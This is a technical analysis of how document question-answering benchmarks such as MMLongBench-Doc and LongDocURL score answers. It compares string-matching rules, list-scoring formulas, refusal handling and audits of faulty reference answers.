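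Correct answers also fail when the reference is much longer. One MMLongBench-Doc question asks what a patient at a campus hospital should do after registering. The 107-character reference is "Go to the medical department you registered at", followed by three example departments in parentheses. An answer that repeats the instruction exactly but leaves out the examples has 46 characters and a similarity of 0.43, so it scores 0. The benchmark prompts models to answer concisely, which makes this kind of shortening likely. LongDocURL's code would give this answer full marks because it deletes parenthesized text from the reference.

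### Strings that must match exactly

Exact matching is meant for strings in which one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. In one of Ma and colleagues' annotation examples, the reference answer is a care home's telephone number, 01983 873655. ANLS would give 0.92 to an answer with one wrong digit. Exact matching correctly gives it 0, but it also gives 0 to the right number written without the space.

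Dates are harder because people write them in several ways. Under the published rule, a date must match exactly, so "1 August 1983" fails against "August 1, 1983". LongDocURL's code recognizes only dates in digits, such as 1983-08-01, and scores written-out dates with ANLS, which gives the wrong date "August 2, 1983" a 0.92 against "August 1, 1983". Existing date-parsing software could fix both errors by converting each string to a day, month and year before the comparison. Numeric dates such as 03/04/2019 would remain ambiguous unless the benchmark recorded whether the document puts the day or the month first.

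### Reference answers that the scorer cannot read

Zhang found six questions in MMLongBench-Doc that no system could get right under the original scorer, because the reference answer did not fit its declared format. Examples are "21%" labelled as an integer, which causes an error in Python, and an empty list. These questions make up 0.6% of the benchmark, so even a perfect system could score only 99.4%. Every system loses the same six, so the ranking is mostly unaffected, but in the results they look like questions that no model can answer.

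Such faults are easy to miss. When LongDocURL's code cannot convert a number, for example, it catches the error and usually records an ordinary score of 0. Developers can find these faults before releasing a benchmark by grading every reference answer as if it were a response. If a reference scores less than 1 against itself, either the annotation or the code is at fault.

Another safeguard is to rely less on format labels. Cheng and colleagues describe a verifier that compares two answers as numbers if it can parse both as numbers, including percentages. Otherwise it checks for mathematical equivalence and then cautiously compares the text. An incorrect label therefore can't make a question unscoreable. But they use this verifier to reward a model during training, and grade their benchmark with an LLM judge.

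### SMuDGE: separate treatment of numbers and text

Nourbakhsh and colleagues designed SMuDGE (Semantics and Multimodal Document Grounded Evaluation) to replace ANLS. It combines a match score, $m$, with a score for where the answer lies in the document.

The match score depends on what the reference contains. For text, it is the edit similarity. For a number, it is 1 if the values are equal and 0 otherwise, although SMuDGE also accepts values that differ by a factor of a hundred, a thousand, a million or a billion. This allows for different ways of writing percentages and financial figures, but it has the same weakness as LongDocURL's treatment of scale words. For a mixture such as "18-29 year olds", SMuDGE separates the digits from the other characters, scores each part and combines them in a weighted harmonic mean:

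$$m = \frac{11}{\dfrac{10}{m_{\text{number}}} + \dfrac{1}{m_{\text{text}}}}$$

If the number is wrong, $m$ is 0 however well the words match. If the number is right and the text similarity is 0.59, $m$ is 0.94. (The paper's worked example gives 0.74 for this case, which is the result with equal weights.)

For the location score, software finds the passages on the page that best match the answer and the reference, then measures the distance $d$ between their centres on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is $g = e^{-d/(1-d)}$, which is 1 when the passages coincide, 0.37 when $d$ is 0.5, and 0 when the answer appears nowhere on the page. The final score is

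$$\alpha m + (1-\alpha) g.$$

In most of their tests, Nourbakhsh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, so location contributes three quarters of the score. They give the example of "up to 1z milligrams", a misreading of "up to 12 milligrams". The number is wrong, so $m$ is 0, but the answer comes from the right place, so the final score is 0.75. That is far too generous as a measure of whether the model answered correctly, though it may be a fair measure of whether it found the right passage. A benchmark meant to measure accuracy should set $\alpha$ to 1, so that only the match score counts.

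To compare SMuDGE with human judgment, the researchers collected pairs of model answers that SMuDGE and edit similarity ranked in opposite orders. The pairs came from DocVQA, a multi-page version of it, and InfographicVQA. Three researchers judged which answer in each pair deserved the higher score, and they agreed closely (mean Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). At least two of them agreed on 180 pairs, and they sided with SMuDGE on most of the pairs from each dataset. On the age-group question, for example, SMuDGE gave "18-29 group" 0.98 and "18-24 year olds" 0.

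This is good evidence that SMuDGE ranks answers better than edit similarity when the two disagree. It doesn't provide an error rate, because the sample left out every pair on which they agreed. The test also used the combined score, so it can't separate the benefit of treating numbers differently from the benefit of checking location.

Strict number matching can also penalize correct answers for how they are written. For a reference of 2.72, one model answered "2. 72", with a stray space. Edit similarity gave it 0.80 and SMuDGE gave it 0, and here the researchers preferred edit similarity. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescored the top of the DocVQA leaderboard, human answers stayed first overall but fell behind two models on numeric questions. The researchers attribute this to people rephrasing numbers, such as by writing "-16.1%" for "(16.1%)" or "about 1,700" for "1,700".

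The rescoring also moved every entry except the human one and Qwen2-VL by at least one place, so the choice of metric affects rankings, but the new ranking isn't necessarily better. The researchers chose 0.25 for $\alpha$ because, on the DUDE dataset, models with higher scores at that setting tended to have confidence estimates that better matched their accuracy. Good calibration is desirable, but it doesn't make an individual answer correct.

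SMuDGE's location check would not work for much of MMLongBench-Doc. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested only answers that appear in the document as a single passage. The total of four field sports and the interest coverage ratio of 17.85 come from counting and calculation, so the correct answer may not appear in the document at all. SMuDGE's separate scoring of numbers and text does not require the answer to appear there, and it could replace plain ANLS for mixed answers.

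### Where rules are dependable

In the hand check by Ma and colleagues, the matching rules caused two wrong grades per 100 responses for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 2% error rate is low, but many of the responses checked were wrong, and clearly wrong answers are easy to reject. If about 43 of the responses in GPT-4o's sample were correct, in line with its overall score, and both errors were false negatives, the rules rejected nearly 5% of its correct responses. The check doesn't break the errors down by format.

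The worked examples suggest that rules are dependable for plain counts, for decimals when the question fixes the unit and precision, and for identifiers and short names that a model copies from the page. They are much less dependable for descriptions, written-out dates, and text whose meaning depends on a number or a negation. Integers and decimals are the answers to 458 of MMLongBench-Doc's 859 answerable questions, so rules can grade roughly half of those questions well if the conversion code is sound.

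Rules have practical advantages over a judge for the formats they handle well. A comparison takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no model call. The same extracted answer always gets the same score, so anyone can reproduce a published result from saved extractions. When a rule is wrong, a reader can find the fault in the code, as with 96,395, and the developers can fix it and quickly rescore every saved answer.

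## Scoring answers that are lists

One MMLongBench-Doc question asks which apps appear on both page 21 and page 62 of a document. GPT-4o named LinkedIn and SlideShare but missed the third, Podcast. Ma and colleagues count this as an error, and their list rule scores it 0. The same answer would score 0.67 under LongDocURL's formula, and its list F1 is 0.80.

The rule for scoring lists can noticeably change a system's overall accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose a system gets 40% of lists completely right and another 40% partly right, with an average list F1 of 0.8 on the partly right ones. Switching from all-or-nothing scoring to list F1 would raise its overall accuracy by about 4.5 points on MMLongBench-Doc and about 10 points on LongDocURL, where 757 of the 2,325 answers (32.6%) are lists.

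### Four formulas

Let the reference have $m$ items and the response $n$ items, and let $s(r,a)$ be the score of response item $a$ against reference item $r$. For ordinary text, $s$ is the edit similarity with a threshold of 0.5.

Ma and colleagues give 0 if the lengths differ. Otherwise they sort both lists, compare the items position by position and keep the lowest score:

$$S_{\text{MMLB}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \neq m \\ \min_i \, s(r_{(i)}, a_{(i)}) & \text{if } n = m \end{cases}$$

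Here $r_{(i)}$ and $a_{(i)}$ are the items in position $i$ after sorting. A list can therefore score no higher than its worst item.

Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *LongDocURL*, considered this too harsh and chose a softer formula. Each reference item takes its best score from anywhere in the response. The scorer averages these scores and reduces the result if the response is too long:

$$S_{\text{LDU}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r} \max_{a} s(r,a) \times \sqrt{\min\left(1, \frac{m}{n}\right)}$$

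A response that is too short gets no length penalty, but it normally loses credit anyway because nothing in it matches the missing items.

List F1 needs a yes-or-no decision on which items match. If $c$ items match, precision is $c/n$, recall is $c/m$, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}.$$

The fourth formula is ANLS*, which Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) designed to extend ANLS to lists and more complex structures. It pairs each reference item with at most one response item, choosing the pairing with the highest total score. For a plain list of strings, it then divides that total by the length of the longer list:

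$$S_{\text{ANLS*}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} s(r,a)}{\max(m,n)}$$

Missing and extra items both lower the score because they have no match. *BoundingDocs* (2025), a document question answering dataset, uses ANLS* as its standard metric.

### The same responses under each rule

The table below applies the formulas to four responses. It assumes that correct items match exactly and that wrong items are too different from the reference to receive any credit. The last column shows the scores from a strict judge like the one in *AgentGym2* (2026), which is prompted to mark both "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect when the reference is "Malia and Sasha".

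| Response | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL | List F1 | ANLS* | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four required items | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 |
| All four required items and one wrong extra | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Five items, one of them a wrong replacement | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Six guesses that include both required items | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

MMLongBench-Doc's rule matches the strict judge on all four. The other formulas differ most on the six guesses. LongDocURL's square root makes its penalty mild, so a response with two thirds of its items wrong still gets more than half marks.

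Some rules don't penalize extra items. A judge prompt in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) sets the score to the share of required items present and ignores extras unless they clearly contradict the reference. The six guesses could score 1.0 under that prompt. By contrast, *FinMTM* (2026), a financial benchmark, gives a multiple-choice answer 0 if it includes any wrong selection, and otherwise the share of correct options selected. Under that rule, the first response in the table would get 0.75 and the other three would get 0.

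List F1 discourages unlikely guesses but rewards moderately likely ones. Adding an item that has probability $q$ of being a new match changes the expected score from $2c/(m+n)$ to $2(c+q)/(m+n+1)$, which is an improvement whenever $q$ is more than half the current F1. A system that has found three of four items (F1 0.86) therefore raises its expected score by adding any item that is at least 43% likely to be right. LongDocURL's formula and ANLS* encourage guessing even more while the response is shorter than the reference, because a wrong extra item then does not lower the score.

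### How sorting misaligns a list

MMLongBench-Doc's rule sorts the lists so that the order of the items doesn't matter. This works when the items are identical strings, but if they differ slightly, sorting can put corresponding items in different positions.

Suppose the reference is "Audit Committee, Board of Directors" and the response is "The Audit Committee, Board of Directors". The extra "The" moves the first item of the response to second place:

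| Position after sorting | Reference | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit Committee | Board of Directors | 0 |
| 2 | Board of Directors | The Audit Committee | 0 |

The list scores 0. With the right pairing, the lowest score would be 0.79, because "Audit Committee" and "The Audit Committee" are four edits apart over 19 characters and the other pair scores 1.

The misspelled care-home list in the extraction prompt is another case, with "Is the servife safe?" for "Is the service safe?" and "Is the serve caring?" for "Is the service caring?". If the reference had the correct spellings, the right pairing would give a lowest score of 0.91. But "servife" comes after "service" alphabetically, so the safety question moves to the end of the list and swaps places with "Is the service well-led?". The lowest score falls only to 0.67 because the mismatched questions still share most of their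 characters.

The same overlap can give credit for a wrong item. If a response replaced the question about safety with a second copy of "Is the service well-led?", the list would still score 0.71.

Anything that changes the start of an item, such as an article, a list number or a quotation mark, can misalign the sorted lists. Capital letters can too, since Python sorts them before lower-case letters unless the code converts the case first. Pairing items by similarity, as ANLS* does, avoids this problem. Trying every pairing is impractical for long lists, since two lists of ten have 3.6 million possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

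LongDocURL's formula avoids the sorting fault and gives the committee response 0.89, but it lets one response item match several reference items. Suppose the reference is "Internal Audit Committee, External Audit Committee" and the response contains only "Internal Audit Committee". That item matches the first reference item exactly and the second with a similarity of 0.92. The response therefore scores 0.96 despite leaving out half the answer, whereas one-to-one pairing would give it 0.50.

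The code in *Welcome to LongDocURL!* also differs from the published formula. It applies the formula only if the first reference item is ordinary text. If that item is a number or a string that needs an exact match, such as a web address, the code joins each list into one string and requires the two strings to be identical. A response of "2021, 2020, 2019" therefore scores 0 against "2019, 2020, 2021", and so does a response that leaves out one year. For these lists, the supposedly more lenient benchmark is stricter than MMLongBench-Doc, which ignores order.

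### Items split, merged or repeated

All of these formulas work only if the extractor has divided the response into the right items. If a response names the departments "Sales, Research and Development, Legal", an extractor could split the middle one into "Research" and "Development". The list then has four items instead of three, so MMLongBench-Doc's rule gives 0. Neither fragment is similar enough to the full name to pass the threshold, so the correct answer scores 0.58 under LongDocURL's formula, 0.57 on list F1 and 0.50 on ANLS*.

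Merging items can be worse. If the extractor returns "Audit Committee and Board of Directors" as one string, both benchmarks give 0 because the string is less than 50% similar to either item. ANLS*, however, can score a bare string too high. It gives full marks to a string that matches any item in the reference list, to stay compatible with older datasets in which a list holds alternative correct answers. Peer and colleagues show that the string "Hello" scores 1.0 against a list of "Hello" and "World", while a list containing only "Hello" scores 0.5. A benchmark that uses ANLS* for required lists should therefore convert every extracted answer to a list before scoring.

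A grader must decide whether to penalize repeated items in a list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web research tasks, computes precision and recall over distinct answers, so repeating a name does not lower the score. Duplicates are harder to handle when one entity appears under two names. If the reference is "IBM, Oracle" and the response is "IBM, International Business Machines, Oracle", a string comparison counts three distinct items in the response and gives a list F1 of 0.80, while MMLongBench-Doc's rule gives 0. A person would probably call the answer redundant but correct.

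Removing all duplicates can also cause errors, because an invoice can contain two identical purchases, and the correct answer to a question about every line item must then include both. ANLS* keeps repeated items for this reason.

### Nested lists and lists in order

Some questions ask for several facts about each item. One question in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark with 9,045 list questions, asks which awards nominated the film *John Wick: Chapter 4* for Best Stunts, along with the recipient and result of each nomination. For the Las Vegas Film Critics Society, the reference gives the film itself as the recipient and "Nominated" as the result. A response could get the award and recipient right but give the result as "Won".

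LongDocURL's code joins the fields of a structured item into one long string, so the wrong result is only a small part of it and the item scores 0.89. ANLS* can compare the fields separately, which gives 0.67. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran have a judge mark the whole item correct or incorrect, so it should score 0. Judging the whole item seems right when the user needs the facts together, since an award paired with the wrong result is a false statement. Scoring the fields separately is more informative for a task like reading invoices, where someone may want to know which fields a system misreads.

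A scorer can handle order more easily if the benchmark records when order matters. MMLongBench-Doc's sorting discards order, so a response that gives the steps of a procedure backwards gets full marks. Annotators for *ListQA* tag the questions that require an order, and the scorer then pairs items by position. A serious weakness of this method is that one missing item can misalign the rest. If the reference is A, B, C, D and the response is B, C, D, every item is one place off and the score is 0.

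*GISA* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking assistants, uses a more lenient measure. It finds the longest run of items that appears in both lists, then repeats the search on either side of that run. With $M$ matching items found this way and $T$ items in the two lists combined, the order score is $2M/T$. The response B, C, D scores 6/7, or 0.86. A complete list in reverse order scores only 0.25, although its ordinary list F1 is 1. *GISA* reports the order score alongside F1, so a reader can tell a missing step from a misplaced one.

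### Paraphrased items

String similarity is less reliable for lists than for single answers because each item is another chance for a false negative. In a list of four countries, "U.S." fails to match "United States" in the reference because the two names have too few characters in common to pass the threshold. If the other three countries match, MMLongBench-Doc's rule still gives the whole list 0, while LongDocURL's formula gives it 0.75. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) reports the same problem with its own F1, which requires exact matches, and adds an LLM judge that accepts such variants.

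Longer items make the problem worse. One of the reference answers that Ma and colleagues revised gives four reasons why a care service wasn't safe. One is a full sentence about too few staff in the evening and at night, and another is "Safeguarding incidents were not investigated or reported appropriately". A model would have to copy such sentences almost word for word to score well, and under the minimum rule a single free paraphrase would reduce the whole list's score to 0.

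Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use code to pair the items and a judge to decide whether each pair matches. The code counts how many words each reference item shares with each response item and finds the best one-to-one pairing. The judge then marks each pair, unpaired response items count as wrong, and the scorer calculates list F1. Because the items are paired first, two lists of ten need ten judge calls instead of a hundred.

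They checked this method against 3,313 human-graded list items from 571 responses. Its F1 correlated with the human F1 at 0.965, and the word-overlap step paired items correctly 99.7% of the time. A large judge was unnecessary, since replacing the 120-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one changed scores by 0.022 on average.

This list rule has the best support, but its test was easier than document grading. The prompt required a fixed list format, so a simple pattern could separate the items, and most answers were names and short facts from Wikipedia tables. Items that share no words with their reference, such as some paraphrased reasons, would be harder to pair. For short document lists, a benchmark could avoid this problem by having the judge compare every answer item with every reference item.

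### When partial credit is appropriate

Partial credit makes sense when the aim is to measure coverage. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the question of which teams Lionel Messi has played for. A model that names three of four clubs has more parametric knowledge than one that names none, and a study of that knowledge should record the difference. Partial credit also suits a search tool whose user will check the results and add to them.

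All-or-nothing scores also depend on list length. If a system gets each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all of the items right in 73% of three-item lists but only 35% of ten-item lists. A low all-or-nothing score could therefore mean that the system reads poorly or that the benchmark has long lists, and item-level scores distinguish these two cases.

The case against partial credit is that many questions ask for a complete set. Someone who asks which regulations a care provider breached, or which drugs a patient must not combine, can't safely use a list with one item missing, and usually can't tell that it is incomplete. An incorrect extra item may be just as harmful, since it could lead someone to act on a breach that never happened.

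Ma and colleagues applied this standard to their own reference answers. They classified the earlier version of the care-service answer as wrong because it gave only one of four reasons. It would be odd to reject an incomplete list from an annotator and then give a model credit for one.

Partial credit also makes a score depend on how the annotator phrased the question. Another MMLongBench-Doc question asks how many of a report's chapter authors come from Columbia University. GPT-4o found two of the three and answered "two", which scores 0 as an integer. If the question had asked for their names, the same reading error would have scored a list F1 of 0.80. An accuracy figure that averages both kinds of score therefore gives different credit for the same mistake.

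The main accuracy figure for a document benchmark should therefore count a list as correct only if it contains every required item and no wrong ones, but the wording may vary. List F1 is useful as a separate measure. Gupta and colleagues report both, and they also distinguish responses that omit correct items from those that find everything but add wrong items. This helps developers decide whether a system needs to read more thoroughly or filter its answers better. Questions that ask for "two examples" or "some of the reasons" need their own rule because they don't call for a complete list.

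### Fractional scores and yes-or-no labels

Human graders usually label responses correct or incorrect. Comparing these labels with fractional scores requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result.

*AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the notes AI agents keep while reading long documents, counted any positive score as correct. On 500 answerable MMLongBench-Doc questions, one of the study's agents averaged 33.4%, and 172 of its responses (34.4%) scored above zero. The cut-off made little difference there, probably because the benchmark's list rule gives most partly correct lists a zero. Under LongDocURL's formula, the same cut-off would accept a list with one correct item out of ten.

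A higher cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because the score combines how closely the wording matches with how much of the list is right. LongDocURL's formula gives 0.89 to "The Audit Committee, Board of Directors", a correct answer with an extra article. It also gives 0.89 to four correct items with one wrong extra, which a strict grader would reject. Requiring a perfect score rejects both answers, and any cut-off up to 0.89 accepts both.

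Averages can mislead in the same way. If every list a system returns has three of the four correct items and nothing else, the mean list F1 is 0.86, but a person who requires complete lists would score its accuracy at 0%. Both numbers are correct, and the difference between them doesn't show whether the program matched the items correctly. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 scored examples by hand and found six disagreements, which they attribute mainly to alternative names, list formatting and partial credit. Disagreements over names and formatting are matching errors, but those over partial credit may only reflect a different standard.

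To test the matching itself, people need to label individual items, as they did for *ListQA*. A researcher can then compute list F1 from these labels and compare it with the program's score, or use the labels to decide whether each whole list is correct.

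## Unanswerable questions and faulty reference answers

About a fifth of MMLongBench-Doc's questions have no answer in the document, so a grader has to recognize refusals. Mistaking an answer for a refusal, or the reverse, changes both overall accuracy and answerability F1.

### How each approach recognizes a refusal

The extraction pipeline treats a response as a refusal if the extractor turns it into the phrase "Not answerable". Entrants to the MMLongBench-Doc leaderboard can score their models with either the official code or VLMEvalKit, a toolkit that covers many benchmarks. In a copy of VLMEvalKit hosted on Hugging Face, the F1 code counts a question as declined only if the extracted text is exactly "Not answerable", including the capital N.

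Any other text counts as an attempt to answer, including "Fail to answer", the label for a model that couldn't read the file. An empty string also counts. The code records one if the extractor leaves out the expected heading or if five calls to it fail in a row, so a network fault can be treated the same as a wrong answer.

Capitalization affects F1 but not accuracy. The scoring code converts each answer to lower case and strips quotation marks, so "not answerable" earns full credit on an unanswerable question. The F1 calculation uses the original text, where the lowercase "n" doesn't match the expected capital, so it counts the same refusal as a successful attempt, which raises precision. Cleaning the text once, before both calculations, would fix this.

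Zhang replaces the phrase with a flag. The judge reads the full response and reports whether the system abstained, along with its verdict on correctness. The system can decline in any words, and the judge can check whether an answer follows the refusal. But the judge is a model, so its flag can be wrong too. Neither Zhang nor Ma and colleagues report how often their method mislabels a refusal.

Many cases are easy for both methods to grade. On the question about devices in a phone manual, Gemini 1.5 Pro responded that the manual has no information on the feature and that it couldn't answer. Both methods should record a refusal and mark it wrong, because the manual names two devices.

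### Refusals that are hard to classify

Sometimes a system declines to answer and then offers a related figure. The extraction prompt's example about Chinese survey respondents is close to this, because the system offers to summarize the American findings. If it had added that 52% of Americans were paying more attention to politics, the extractor could return either "52%" or "Not answerable", because the prompt has no rule for this case. Under Zhang's rubric, only a clean refusal counts, and a system that volunteers the nearest figure has given an answer.

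The strict rule prevents a system from earning credit on both answerable and unanswerable questions by responding to every question with a refusal and a guess. However, it also fails an accurate and helpful response, since the American figure is true and correctly labeled. A finer rule would depend on how the response presents the figure, counting "Probably about 52%" as an answer to the question about Chinese respondents, but not "52% of Americans." This seems fairer, but it gives the judge another close call to make, so verdicts would probably be less consistent.

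When a model can't read the file, the extraction pipeline records "Fail to answer" and rightly gives no credit. It also counts the response as an attempt, which is harder to defend because the response contains no claim about the document. Zhang describes only one flag for abstaining and no separate label for unreadable files. If the judge accepted "I can't open this document" as a refusal, a system could earn credit on all 208 unanswerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc-V2 without opening a file. A third label for unreadable files, given no credit and counted separately in the results, would solve both problems.

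Questions with a false premise are also difficult. One such question is whether page 30 of a 20-page document has blue handwritten words. GPT-4o responded that it does. A better response, "No, the document has only 20 pages", identifies the problem but begins with what looks like an answer. An extractor that favors concise answers might keep only "No", which scores 0 against "Not answerable". A judge that reads the whole sentence is more likely to recognize the refusal.

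### Overall accuracy and answerability F1

Overall accuracy is the total credit a system earns divided by the number of questions, with a correct refusal worth as much as a correct answer. Ma and colleagues report F1 without giving its formula, but the VLMEvalKit code supplies it. Let $A$ be the number of answerable questions, $T$ the number that the system tried to answer, and $C$ the credit it earned on answerable questions. Recall is $C/A$ and precision is $C/T$, so

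$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{A+T}.$$

(The code calculates precision from the credit on all attempted questions. This gives the same result unless an attempt at an unanswerable question earns credit, as the lower-case refusal does.)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable. A system tries to answer 90 and gets 60 right. It declines the other ten, eight of which are unanswerable. Its accuracy is 68/100, or 0.68. Its recall is 60/80 and its precision is 60/90, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The table compares this result with two kinds of extraction error and with a second system:

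| Case | Right answers | Correct refusals | Attempts | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, graded correctly | 60 | 8 | 90 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Extractor turns six right answers into refusals | 54 | 8 | 84 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Extractor turns six correct refusals into wrong answers | 60 | 2 | 96 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Second system, graded correctly | 60 | 0 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Both extraction errors lower accuracy by six points. Losing correct answers lowers F1 more than losing refusals does, because it reduces both $C$ and $T$.

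The second system guesses at all 20 unanswerable questions and declines ten answerable ones that it would have got wrong, yet its F1 equals the first system's. The formula gives no direct credit for a correct refusal. It rewards a system for attempting fewer questions, whether the skipped ones are unanswerable or merely difficult.

Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can reward a system for declining too often. A system that declined every question would score 20.6% on MMLongBench-Doc, more than the 17.4% that Claude 3 Opus scored from page images in 2024. When Ma and colleagues tested models on OCR text instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro had higher accuracy than GPT-4o (31.2% against 30.1%) but lower F1 (24.8% against 30.5%). Gemini scored 73.4% on unanswerable questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o, and nearly half of its accuracy score came from correct refusals.

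Reporting refusals separately avoids both weaknesses. *PeerQA* (2025), a dataset of questions from scientific peer reviews, treats answerability as a classification task and reports precision and recall for each class. In one setting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model declined 88% of the 112 unanswerable questions but also 75% of the 383 answerable ones, so only 26% of its refusals were correct.

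The same figures would reveal the first extraction error in the table, because it lowers the share of the system's refusals that are correct from 80% (eight of ten) to 50% (eight of 16). These measures don't show whether the attempted answers are right, so a benchmark also needs to report accuracy on answerable questions.

### "None" or "not answerable"

Annotators sometimes disagree about how to record the answer when a document doesn't contain what a question is about. MMLongBench-Doc has 287 questions that begin with "how many". Zhang found 14 about absent things, such as cats, tigers and airplanes, with a reference answer of 0. Another 56 have the reference answer "Not answerable", including some in nearly the same form. For one brochure, the reference answer is zero of each for the number of dogs and cats on page 17, but "Not answerable" for the number of people with sunglasses on page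 5.

A system that answers "none" loses credit on one group, and a system that declines loses credit on the other. Neither habit has much to do with how well the system reads. Zhang therefore reviewed all 208 unanswerable questions in the revised benchmark and changed 14 references to accept "0" or "none" as well as a refusal. (These are not the 14 questions whose reference was already 0.)

"None" is acceptable only if the part of the document that the question names exists and the thing asked about is verifiably absent from it. One street photograph, for example, shows three cars and a box truck but no bicycle, so "none" is correct for a question about bicycles. If a question asks about pages 200 to 205 of a shorter document, those pages don't exist, so only a refusal is correct.

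Three other kinds of question also fail the test:

- The document never covers the subject. A survey of media use in Nepal has no data on Beijing, so "none" would be a claim about Beijing that the survey can't support.
- The question asks what is missing from an unlimited set, such as which signal icons do not appear in a status bar. Nobody could list every such icon.
- The document has fewer items than the question requires. One question asks for another two companies, but the slide deck has only one more that qualifies.

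The slide-deck question passed two reviews as a case where "none" was correct, but a program then counted the candidates and found one. Zhang therefore recommends that a program confirm the set is empty before anyone changes the reference. If the change is wrong, the benchmark will keep accepting a wrong answer, and the results won't show the error. This check is easy for text and embedded images, which code can count, but harder for the contents of a photograph, which a person or a vision model has to inspect.

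The changes affect 1.3% of the questions, so they can change accuracy by at most 1.3 points. They also leave a small inconsistency in F1, because the 14 questions still count as unanswerable. If the judge doesn't flag "none" as an abstention, the response counts as a correct attempt and raises precision, but it can't raise recall.

### The 106 corrections

In August 2026, Zhang published corrections to 106 annotations in MMLongBench-Doc, nearly a tenth of the benchmark:

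| Problem | Corrections | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 26 | The question is sound, but the reference disagrees with the document. |
| Defective question | 19 | The question has a fault such as a wrong page, a wrong year or a false premise. |
| Ambiguous question | 19 | Two readings are defensible, and the reference fits only one. |
| Incomplete answer | 16 | The reference omits items or an equally correct form of the answer. |
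| Should be answerable | 14 | The reference is "Not answerable", but the document has a definite answer. |
| Wrong file | 10 | The benchmark supplies a different document from the one the annotators used. |
| Should be unanswerable | 2 | The reference gives an answer that the document doesn't support. |

Many wrong reference answers came from small reading errors. In a troubleshooting table, an annotator apparently counted some wrapped lines as separate entries and recorded 17 instead of 15. Others applied a percentage of internet users to everyone in a survey, or copied a value from the next row, which is especially hard to notice because the value looks plausible. Amazon's return allowance fell from 156 to 62, a change of -60.3%, but the reference answer was 60.3%.

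Zhang revised the 38 defective or ambiguous questions. One asked for a company's total debt, but the company's filing lists short-term borrowings, long-term debt and leases separately. Adding "all debt plus all lease liabilities" settled whether to include leases but raised a new doubt about $41 million of borrowings that appear only in a note. The final version names the lines on the balance sheet. Specific wording helps under either grading approach, because neither code nor an LLM judge can determine which definition the annotator had in mind.

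The ten questions in the "wrong file" row all belong to one document, which the benchmark distributes under the wrong filename. Veselka (2026), in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, also found ten questions with a mismatched document, almost certainly the same ones. One asks about health effects in India and Thailand, but the file is about digital marketing. Veselka removed nine of them and made the tenth unanswerable, while Zhang removed all ten. Removal seems better, because declining to answer a health question about a marketing document is a very easy test. Zhang also removed a duplicate question with two contradictory references, "46%" and "Not answerable", which leaves 1,071 questions about 134 documents.

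The original reference was wrong in 42 of the corrections. It gave a wrong answer in 26 of them and mislabeled whether the question could be answered in the other 16. A perfect system would lose 3.9 points on these questions alone.

Zhang argues that errors in reference answers lower the scores of strong systems the most, because a weak system would usually miss the question anyway. If the errors fell on questions of average difficulty, a system with a true accuracy of 80% would lose about three points and a system at 30% would lose about one. That would narrow the gap between them without reversing their order. The order could change if one system tended to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

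### How the audit chose its questions

Zhang looked for errors among questions that one document question-answering system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This is an efficient way to find wrong references, but it misses any question where the system made the same mistake as the annotator. It also tends to favour the chosen system, because each correction that accepts its answer raises its score, while errors that lower only other systems' scores remain uncorrected.

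The original benchmark gives a measured example of this effect. During quality control, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the questions and sent every disagreement with the reference answers back to the annotators, who found problems in 13.8% of the samples. The annotators also checked one another's work. After both steps, GPT-4o's score had risen by 1.5 points, while GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro had each gained 0.4. The difference was small, but it favoured the model whose answers had been used to flag references for review.

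Zhang works at PageIndex, a company that builds document question-answering tools, and so has a commercial interest in how such systems score. The paper doesn't name the system behind the audit. But every correction is public beside the original, nearly always with the supporting page or arithmetic, so readers can check individual changes. The record gives no reasoning for 13 of the corrections.

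Zhang's audit fully checked the look-up, calculation, comparison and verification questions, but not the 356 questions that ask for a count or a list. On about 95 of those 356, a capable system disagrees with the reference answer, and Zhang couldn't prove the reference wrong. Some of these reference answers are probably wrong too.

Without a random sample, the 106 corrections can't provide an error rate for the whole benchmark. Veselka, who works at LightOn, instead used a model-based pipeline to find conflicts between document, question and answer, which flagged 342 of 1,091 examples. After reviewing these by hand, Veselka modified 251, removed 16 and left 75 unchanged. The changes include spelling and grammar fixes as well as corrected answers, so they don't provide an error rate for reference answers either. One fix replaced "least cost", a typo that could mislead a careful reader, with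 "lease cost".

Veselka reports that scores on the corrected version are generally higher but correlate strongly with scores on the original. This suggests that faulty annotations haven't badly distorted comparisons between models of very different ability, though the ranking of two systems a point apart could still reverse.

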